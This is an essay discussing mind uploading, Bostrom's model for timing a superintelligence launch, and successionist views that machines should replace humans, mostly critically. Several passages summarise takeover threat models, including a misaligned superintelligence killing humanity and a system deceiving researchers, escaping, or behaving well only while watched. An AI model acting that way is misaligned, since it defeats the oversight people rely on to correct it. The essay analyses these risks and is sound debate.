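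The figures in the table are for copies that run only while they work. A copy who wants to exist all day has to earn $48 every 24 hours, which means $4 an hour if she works 12 hours and $3 if she works 16. Employers would prefer a copy who asks for $3 an hour over one who asks for $4, so the market would favour people who were content with very little rest. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans, chosen for how well they work.

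He doesn't think such lives would have to be miserable. An em need never be hungry or ill, and a beautiful virtual house costs little more to run than an ugly one. Someone who judges the future impersonally might even prefer the bottom row of the table if each life in it is worth living, because it contains 25 times as many people. But for a woman deciding whether to upload, it matters more whether she would have savings, since a person who owned shares in the computer industry could live well without competing for work.

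The conclusion follows from ordinary supply and demand if people may copy themselves freely and employers compete. A law that limited copying could keep wages up, but it would have to apply nearly everywhere, because a single accountant willing to be copied could fill every accounting vacancy. The assumption that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI can do the same jobs is shakier. It now looks unlikely, given how much work AI already does while nobody has yet emulated even a worm. Uploads might then compete with software that is cheaper to run, and their wages could fall below the cost of running them. Those without savings would depend on charity or the state.

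### What would a copy be worth?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects cheap copying to lower the value people place on life. He thinks our society values life partly because a person is expensive to raise and hard to replace. Machines made physical labour less valuable, and printed books and then electronic files did the same to expert knowledge. Hutter remarks that governments would stop paying his public university salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free.

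Hutter thinks people would also value their own lives less. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous sport, since they would lose at most a day. Laws against experimenting on artificial minds might never appear. He suggests that if such minds are plentiful or backed up, it may even become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill them, much as people now do with software.

People might plausibly behave this way, which is rather frightening, but the view is mistaken as ethics because the cost of replacing something doesn't determine how much it matters. There are about eight times as many people as in 1800, and a toothache hurts each of them as much as it would have then. A conscious upload who did not want to die would have the same objection to being killed whether she cost $2 or $2 million to make.

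The backup might weaken her objection, depending on what she believes about identity. Hutter is confident that a person survives copying, so he can regard deletion as the loss of a day. Someone who thinks the copy would be somebody else would regard deletion as death. Even if Hutter is right, a backup doesn't make up for suffering. Restoring yesterday's copy of a tortured woman would give her a life without the memory of torture, but somebody would still have been tortured.

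### Who owns the computer?

An upload runs on a machine, and unless she owns it, somebody else decides whether it stays on. The owner could pause her, slow her down, read her memories or make copies of her without telling her. If she fell behind with the rent, the owner could stop running her, and it is not obvious whether the law should treat this as eviction or killing. The owner could also change what she wants. An employer, for example, might make her enjoy accountancy so that she was happy to work 16 hours a day.

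Sandberg's reasoning shows why uploads would be vulnerable, although he does not discuss them. He argues that someone whose body is under threat must obey, and that people need a right to own property because they cannot live without tools. For an upload, the body and the tool are the same object, the computer she runs on. A negative right would not be enough for an upload without money. It would forbid the computer's owner to alter her against her will, but would not oblige anyone to keep her running.

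Uploads could reduce the danger by owning their hardware in common, or by having a legal right to move to another host. Such a right would be hard to enforce, because a copy held secretly on a private computer could not contact the police. Sandberg also warns that a central authority's mistake about people's bodies harms everyone under it, whereas an individual's mistake mostly harms that individual. A company that hosted a million uploads would have more power over them than any government has had over its citizens, and a careless software update could harm them all at once.

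## Is superintelligence worth the risk to people alive today?

Someone who would never upload her mind might still want superintelligence, because it might cure her and stop her body from failing. Only people still alive when superintelligence arrives could benefit, and it might also kill everyone.

### The hope

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes what people alive today could gain. An aligned superintelligence (one whose goals match what its makers intend) might find cures for every disease and restore old people to youthful health. Doctors could regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's or destroy every tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. A superintelligence could also help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, and none of these benefits requires mind uploading.

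About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence is not safe either. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that it is equally true that everyone will die if nobody builds it, though more slowly. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play, while Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. The patient may die in surgery, but she will certainly die of her heart disease if she refuses it. She may do best to wait a while for a more skilful surgeon.

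### When would a launch lengthen lives?

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

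(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If the launch added 20 years and also made life twice as good, the limit would rise from 33 per cent to 67 per cent.

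The arithmetic is correct, but Bostrom wrote in reply to a critic that the model shows only that average life expectancy goes up, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also admitted to choosing the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so about 2 per cent of people die who would have survived without the wait. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best wait under these assumptions is only eight months.

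In general the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which it falls. If the answer is below zero, the best time is now. The table gives some of the waits listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, along with the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, which follows from the same formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | Launch once risk is below |
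|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | 97% |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

The waits are longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress, because very fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. More alarmingly, the last column shows that when safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, launching is optimal in the model even though it is more likely than not to kill everyone.

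The model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. A death rate of 2.5 per cent a year would mean about 550,000 deaths a day worldwide, more than three times the real number. Bostrom gets the average remaining lifespan right, at 40 years, but assumes that people are equally likely to die in any year, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using the true death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, with safety improving by a tenth each year, lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk is now 20 per cent, the best time to wait increases from eight months to roughly ten years. The 97 per cent limit stays the same because it depends only on the averages.

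### Impatience, better lives and caution

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3 per cent annually. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If safety never improves, this discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

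If life after a launch is twice as good, that limit goes back up to about 72 per cent. But when waiting reduces the risk, a better life afterwards can justify only so much risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is better to wait while it is above about 34 per cent, however good life afterwards would be, because a person has to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Many people would also say they value their first extra century more than their tenth, and few would toss a coin to decide whether they died at once or lived twice as long. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard curve from health economics, but the caution it assumes is fairly mild. Ignoring discounting, someone with his middle setting would refuse the coin toss but accept a 60 per cent chance of living twice as long against a 40 per cent chance of immediate death, which plenty of people would also refuse.

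Each row of the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | Now |
| Caution about long lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

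The right-hand column shows that the exact numbers deserve little weight, since reasonable changes move the best date from today to 29 years away and back again. The waits in the middle column vary less, but after the 8.4-year wait in the last row, the launch still has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### Move fast, then pause

Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, safety researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps get its help. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

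On those assumptions, if the risk is 20 or 50 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause is about 16 months. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should often hurry. If it would otherwise take five years to build and the risk is 20 per cent today, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would have been. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the system quickly, then pause before launching it.

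Saving a pause for when it would do most good is sensible, but the length of the pause depends almost entirely on the assumed schedule. The best pauses in the paper cluster at about four months, 16 months and just over six years, exactly when the assumed rates of progress drop. In the 16-month case, a risk of 50 per cent has fallen only to about 26 per cent by launch. Nobody knows whether the burst of progress will happen, and if it didn't, anyone who had hurried to reach it would have given up years of preparation.

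In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, but they run tests that a dangerous system usually fails. They launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it doesn't. This is better than fixing a launch date in advance, provided that whoever is in charge will wait when the results are bad. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, it could come too early and discredit later pauses, or it could become a permanent ban. Whether governments could enforce a pause is a separate question.

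### Whose operation is it?

People awaiting superintelligence face very different risks of dying before it arrives. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so if she cares only about how long she lives, she loses nothing by waiting ten years for a safer launch. Someone with a one in ten chance of dying this year should want a launch as soon as the risk from launching drops below about 48 per cent, if that risk is falling by a tenth each year. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date for everybody.

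That last step assumes the worst off would get the treatment. In the model everyone who survives the launch lives for 1,400 years on average, and Bostrom leaves aside which countries or people would benefit most. Suppose only a tenth of people received the treatment. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the formula would still approve a risk of up to 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for nothing. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the point with a world in which only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. That would raise the average by less than five hours. (LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded.)

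Other readers asked about different ways to stay alive. Medicine that slowed ageing without superintelligence would greatly reduce the number of people who die waiting. In one variation Bostrom considers, people expect age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, and a wait of 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten does now. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. Asked about cryonics, he replied that present methods of preservation may already be good enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. People willing to be preserved until superintelligence arrives have little reason to hurry its development.

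Death is also the worst outcome in the model, but several commenters feared worse, such as a small group controlling the machines and keeping everybody else in servitude for centuries. Including such outcomes would lower the level of risk worth taking, though nobody can say by how much.

### What if people want humanity to continue?

Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, in which extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and people who might have lived later don't count. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that even people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

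Bostrom answered that concern for children is roughly offset by younger people's concern for parents who cannot wait. He also said that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a study of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work. The first answer is reasonable, but the second is not, because a living person's hope that there will be people in a thousand years is one of that person's own interests, and a study of what is best for existing people should include it.

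The reader who found the misprint also worked out the effect of giving up 10 per cent of life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. People could then expect to live another 1,008 years on average instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

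Another commenter said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked the whole human future on slim chances of immortality. The formula rules out most such gambles because it requires about a 3 per cent chance of success, which no alchemist had. But it would have justified using any elixir with a 5 per cent chance of working and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone and so preventing all later births.

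Bostrom called the person-affecting view one possible part of a fuller ethical view, worth studying separately because ethics is complicated. He did not defend it as correct, and he ended the paper by saying that the analysis supports no particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the conclusion without the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), mentions the person-affecting view but not the disclaimer about policy.

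### Did anyone ask the patient?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom's paper shocked him, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI. He calls the passage that postpones the impersonal view a "kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. Häggström argues that Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first and should take responsibility for that choice. He fears that people who run AI companies will treat the paper as encouragement.

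Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which even he feels goes a little too far, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Going ahead anyway, on the grounds that they have misjudged their own interests, would be a kind of paternalism, which Häggström rejects when it carries a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

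When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can study what would be good for people without deciding who should choose, and that the real decision will probably come from far from ideal processes. This is true, but the comparison with surgery is still weak, because a patient who accepts a risky operation risks only herself, while a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including those who refused.

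Consent doesn't settle the matter entirely in favour of waiting, because people who die during a long delay may not have agreed to it either. But a vote could stop a few people from imposing the larger and less reversible of the two risks on everyone else.

### If future people count

For most of his career, Bostrom stressed the opposite side of this question. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of people who could live if civilisation spread beyond Earth. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people lived as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

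Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts future people should make safety her overriding priority, even though this argument seems to favour the greatest possible speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

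For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the person-affecting model gave a best wait of eight months before launch. Someone who counted all those future people equally should wait about 160 years, as long as nothing else threatened civilisation. If other dangers had a one in a thousand chance each year of ending it, and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait would be about 29 years.

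Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent. He wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of those people dying of old age, and in 2026 he works out that balance. The later paper focuses on this view rather than on the view that future people count too. Someone who finds both views partly convincing has good reason to prefer waiting years or decades, since even a modest concern for future people outweighs much of the reason to hurry. Successionists would object that those future people need not be human.

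### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first held the kind of view that Bostrom's surgery argument supports. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), written when he was a teenager, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, partly because 150,000 people were dying every day. He saw little need to plan what goals such a machine should have. He reasoned that if anything was truly worth doing, a mind far wiser than ours would discover it and do it.

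He gave up that premise soon after co-founding his institute in 2000. He came to think that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine which goals a mind has, so a machine could understand human morality perfectly and still not care about it. For the next two decades he tried to work out how to build a machine that would care. By 2022 he had publicly lost confidence that researchers would solve the problem in time, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

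His values hardly changed. He still thought that superintelligence was possible, that it would be immensely powerful, and that a good one would be wonderful. But he stopped believing that it would be good by default, and later that anyone would soon learn how to make it good.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this to argue for a ban. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they don't understand what the numbers mean. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that contain none. A superintelligence would probably end up with goals equally far from what its makers intended. It would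 have reason to kill humans, because they would be using resources it could use and might build a rival to it, and it would be clever enough to succeed. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not do so here because nobody would survive.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because keeping them alive would use very few of its resources. Bostrom says it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. But a machine that merely kept a few humans alive would not have provided the cures or the 1,400 years of life that made the risk seem worth taking.

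The more practical disagreement is about the pause between building a superintelligent system and releasing it. Bostrom wants to reach that pause quickly because he expects researchers to learn a great deal from studying the system. Yudkowsky and Soares think it may be too late by then, since a system clever enough to be worth studying might also be clever enough to deceive the researchers or escape, which would make the pause the most dangerous period.

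Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is less about ethics than it first appears. In Bostrom's original model, someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent should delay superintelligence by about 16 years if safety improves by a tenth each year, by 35 years if it improves by 1 per cent, and for ever if it never improves. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban with no end date on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yet they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically enhanced humans, much cleverer than anyone alive, might one day be able to build it safely, which is a transhumanist plan. That would probably come too late for most people alive today.

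## Should machines take over from humans?

Bostrom, Häggström and Yudkowsky disagree about how much risk is worth taking, but they all count the end of humanity as a loss. Successionists may not, because they think it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism. *Alignment and succession*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, points out that the view covers two different futures. In one, machines make the important decisions but people go on living. In the other, only machines remain, and the universe is supposed to be just as good or better. Someone could happily accept the first future and still be horrified by the second.

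### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children*, Moravec starts from the fact that humans pass on information through culture as well as genes. Much of our culture is now stored in libraries and computers, but it still needs people to maintain it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture will no longer need people. Our DNA will then be "out of a job", he writes, and the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

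In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040 and to take over nearly all productive work. He predicted that most people would not accept being poor while a few owners lived off the robots, so they would vote to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age until it was close to birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Engineers would build all of company law into the robots' motives, and law-abiding robot companies would band together against any that went rogue.

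Moravec expected the machines to work for a while for the people they would eventually replace. He thought they could be made to enjoy it, and had few qualms about keeping even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". Bondage is an odd way to treat machines he regarded as our children, and it would be a serious wrong if they were conscious and wanted something else.

Moravec allowed that people might describe the outcome either as humanity producing "a worthy successor" or as humanity transforming itself into something new. The description matters less to people who upload than to those who don't, because only people who upload have any chance of being part of what comes next.

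### If it can't be stopped, should people welcome it?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs through rewards), argues that succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation runs the whole world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
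2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans". Many transhumanists hope for a world run by augmented humans, so the four statements don't show that machines will replace us, even if all are true. The fourth statement is also doubtful as a general rule. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans don't usually rule the others, and Moravec's robots serve voters who are far less clever than they are.

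In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds, "in which case it should be embraced". But this doesn't follow. Everyone's parents will die, and that is no reason to embrace their deaths. Sutton also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability can't be what makes it good.

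Persuading people to welcome succession may comfort them, but it won't change the outcome if succession will happen whatever they think. If their attitude does make a difference, at least part of the outcome is not inevitable, and they should ask what they are being invited to welcome. Patel made a similar point about Russia before the revolution, where someone who thought the tsar was ruining the country still needed to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind.

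Sutton has other reasons for optimism. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building an intelligent machine would be a triumph. He also sees it as the latest in a series of great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now designs things that can themselves design. In his view, designers would understand how their creations worked, whereas parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. However, today's developers don't understand their systems in this way. A development that is hugely important "from the point of view of the universe", as Sutton puts it, could also be a disaster for those who live through it.

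Sutton thinks that humanity's record is poor and that people should not feel entitled to control the future for ever. But he also wants change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Succession cannot be both voluntary and inevitable, because an inevitable succession would happen even if people refused.

Others who think a machine takeover is inevitable conclude only that humans should prepare for it. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told the artist Dike Blair that he saw "no alternative but retirement" and that the trick was to manage it gracefully. This is sensible advice if he is right that there is no alternative, because people can prepare for something without approving of it.

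### Do greater minds matter more?

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, wants people to build what he calls a worthy successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining it as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". His podcast asks guests what comes "after man", and in June 2025 he held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion.

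Faggella's argument depends on the word "subsequently", which makes moral value follow from ability. People don't usually reason this way about each other. A surgeon's broken leg is no worse than a gardener's. Faggella's best reply is probably that the gap between two people is tiny, and that most of us do think a person matters more than a mouse. But we think so mainly because of what a person can feel, plan and lose. Cockroaches are very good at surviving, but people don't value them for it. A machine could be better than us at everything and feel nothing, in which case nothing could go well or badly for it.

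Even if a machine were conscious and its life were far richer than ours, it wouldn't follow that it should replace us. On most views, people matter more than dogs, but that is no reason to get rid of dogs. Greater minds could exist alongside humans, and in a universe with so many unused stars, they would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to us.

The No Set Gauge essayist objects instead that nobody can say what the greater thing is supposed to be. Some people in technology say complexity is what has value. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces something. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of *Hamlet*, because the only way to reproduce it is to copy it out. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is highest when everything is a thin cloud of gas. The essayist suspects that "intelligence" escapes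 this kind of objection only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to see what its maximum would look like. According to the essay, Faggella avoids the problem by inventing a word, "potentia", for what ultimately matters.

The essay illustrates this with someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. Readers on LessWrong found this unfair. One replied that a better forest would obviously not be plastic, and might have trees as big as redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes. The same reader imagined people who get to know a wise and compassionate AI and decide to leave it as their descendant instead of having children. This kind of successionism doesn't try to maximise anything, so the objection about definitions doesn't apply to it. But it is a choice about one's own family, and doesn't give anyone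 the right to make that choice for other people.

Another reader felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to machines, since neither would be much like people today. That may be true, but it justifies indifference about the distant future rather than a preference for machines. It also doesn't apply to the people who would be alive if machines took over, who on many forecasts would include most people alive now.

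The essayist finally recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their place in the world without first proving that they deserve it. A reader pointed out that AI companies could defend their business in the same way, and that a superintelligence could defend its claim to the whole universe. Territoriality therefore can't settle who ought to win, but it does give people grounds to reject the narrower demand that they give way as soon as somebody shows that something better is possible.

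### Would machines carry our values on?

A parent can die content if her children carry on what she cared about. The Futurist (1999) quoted Moravec as saying that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values" and could be seen as "children of our minds". But in Moravec's scenario, voters write company law into the machines' motives, which would hardly be necessary if the machines were certain to share our goals and values.

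Patel told Sutton that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them. Patel would settle for raising AI as good parents raise children, to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Even Sutton, a leading successionist, does not promise that our values will survive. He asked whether there are any universal values to teach, and said that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

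Some people don't want human values to survive unchanged. An essay from Forethought, a research group, makes a case for handing important decisions to AIs that would revise their values after careful reflection. It argues that a world fixed on roughly present human values would probably miss almost everything of value that is possible. The essay also considers the worry that what such AIs discovered might be strange, and bad by our standards. A machine that is free to revise our values may give up the ones we most want it to keep, unless it revises them only in ways we would accept.

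Even if machines inherited our values, the argument would not support replacing us. Most people want their children to live and to have some say in their own lives. A machine that shared those wishes might offer to run things for us, but it would not want to get rid of us.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system when the computer is switched on. Ginevra Davis notes in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) that a bootloader isn't necessarily deleted afterwards, but its work is done.

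Musk had used the image as a warning in 2014, when he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said it was "unfortunately" increasingly likely that they were. In April 2025 he repeated the idea without the "unfortunately". *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described the new post as turning the old warning into a form of success, although Musk still had concerns about safety.

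Many readers thought Musk's post endorsed the replacement of humanity. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects several of their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a "successor species".

The post doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't say what happens to the bootloader, and "a" success condition need not be the only one. Musk's view is clearer in an interview broadcast on 20 October. In the Chinese version, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects people to lose control to superintelligence, which will watch them from a distance, as humans watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He says the danger to human survival remains, but since no single person can stop the race, he would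 rather take part and try to steer it.

So Musk seems to expect humans to survive without being in charge. He hopes that machines built to be curious and love truth would find human civilisation too interesting to destroy. This isn't very reassuring, since biologists are curious about mice and still kill them in experiments. A curious machine might also be satisfied with a few thousand humans, who would have no more say over their survival than chimpanzees have over whether their reserve stays open.

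Whatever Musk intended, the post measures humanity's success by what happens to superintelligence. If machines filled the galaxy and every human was dead, the condition he named would still be met.

### Does transhumanism lead to extinction?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks transhumanism leads to views like these. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and a group of related movements, and calls many of their members "pro-extinctionist". In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes two ways digital beings might replace our species. People could upload themselves, or they could build AIs entirely separate from us. Torres cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often meets people in AI who think it would be good to "wipe out people", and some who consider it unethical to have human babies. Torres also mentions an interview in which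 the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should endure and hesitated before answering yes.

Transhumanists usually give the FAQ's answer, that enhancement is an option for people who want it and not a plan to replace anyone. Hughes and Eli Sennesh have also replied to Torres in an essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", listed by Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

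Much depends on what counts as extinction. If everyone chose to become posthuman over several centuries, no humans would be left, but the change need not have killed anyone. Torres doesn't accept this for uploading, because Torres thinks an upload would be a different person, so if everybody uploaded, everybody would have died. For uploading, then, the charge is only as strong as the argument that a person can't survive it, and philosophers disagree about that. The charge doesn't apply to people who, like Thiel, want longer lives in their own bodies.

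The charge is stronger against those who want separate machines to take over. Some prominent transhumanists have held that view, and it is related to uploading, which Moravec discussed in the same book as mind children. If a mind can run on silicon, a world without biological bodies could still contain minds, and perhaps good lives. Successionists need that premise, and most transhumanists accept it. But it doesn't follow that such minds should replace us, and transhumanists who care about personal choice have good reason not to accept that conclusion.

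Torres's political argument is stronger. Some writers on AI safety imagine people willingly handing power to trustworthy superintelligences. Torres objects that they haven't considered how this would happen when nearly everyone else opposes it. Torres puts the number opposed at about 8.3 billion, which can't be right because that is the entire population of the Earth. Still, a handover that only a minority wanted could provoke violent resistance, and machines that were kind to everyone afterwards would not make up for that.

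### An immigration policy for machines

In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) tries to keep transhumanism and reject successionism. Agar argued from species-relativism that people should not create beings with interests and powers alien to their own. Hughes thinks this is a good argument against superintelligent machines but a poor one against enhanced humans.

A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and pay for, whereas Hughes thinks superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, serve their owners' profits and are opaque even to their makers.

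Hughes has argued for decades that any sufficiently conscious being should count morally, so he can't simply exclude machines. Instead he proposes a conservative immigration policy for them. He argues that evolution has produced only a small part of the range of possible minds, and that few of the minds machines might have would fit into human society. He therefore wants democratic states to decide whether and how "self-willed AI" emerges, examine its values and behaviour, and extend its legal rights as it earns trust. Widening the moral circle, he writes, doesn't require letting newcomers "murder or subjugate" those already inside. Sutton appeals to the point of view of the universe, but Hughes thinks it doesn't matter from that point of view who wins, and that humans may as well side with the only creators of value they know of.

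This position is reasonable, but it requires a clearer line between enhanced humans and machines than Hughes has. He says himself that the boundary between human and posthuman is arbitrary. An upload who ran a thousand times faster than a brain and made a million copies of herself would also arrive all at once, although she was once human. If the aim is to live together in "rough equality", the policy should apply to her too. Hughes could accept this, but then he would have to agree with Agar about some posthumans.

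Border control is also an awkward comparison because companies are building these minds inside the country. A machine clever enough to be dangerous might behave well while officials were watching. And if it was conscious from the start, it would have interests before it had earned any rights. Hughes therefore has good reason to want the decision made before such minds exist. Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, calls democratic control the central political question of the time.

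### The November 2026 dispute over control

Seven weeks after Musk's post, the leaders of the AI companies were arguing about control in public. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity "will — and in many cases should" hand authority to superintelligent systems. Ball told Mills that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect this, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Ball was distinguishing between expecting a handover and supporting one, a distinction that much of the later argument did not make.

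Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

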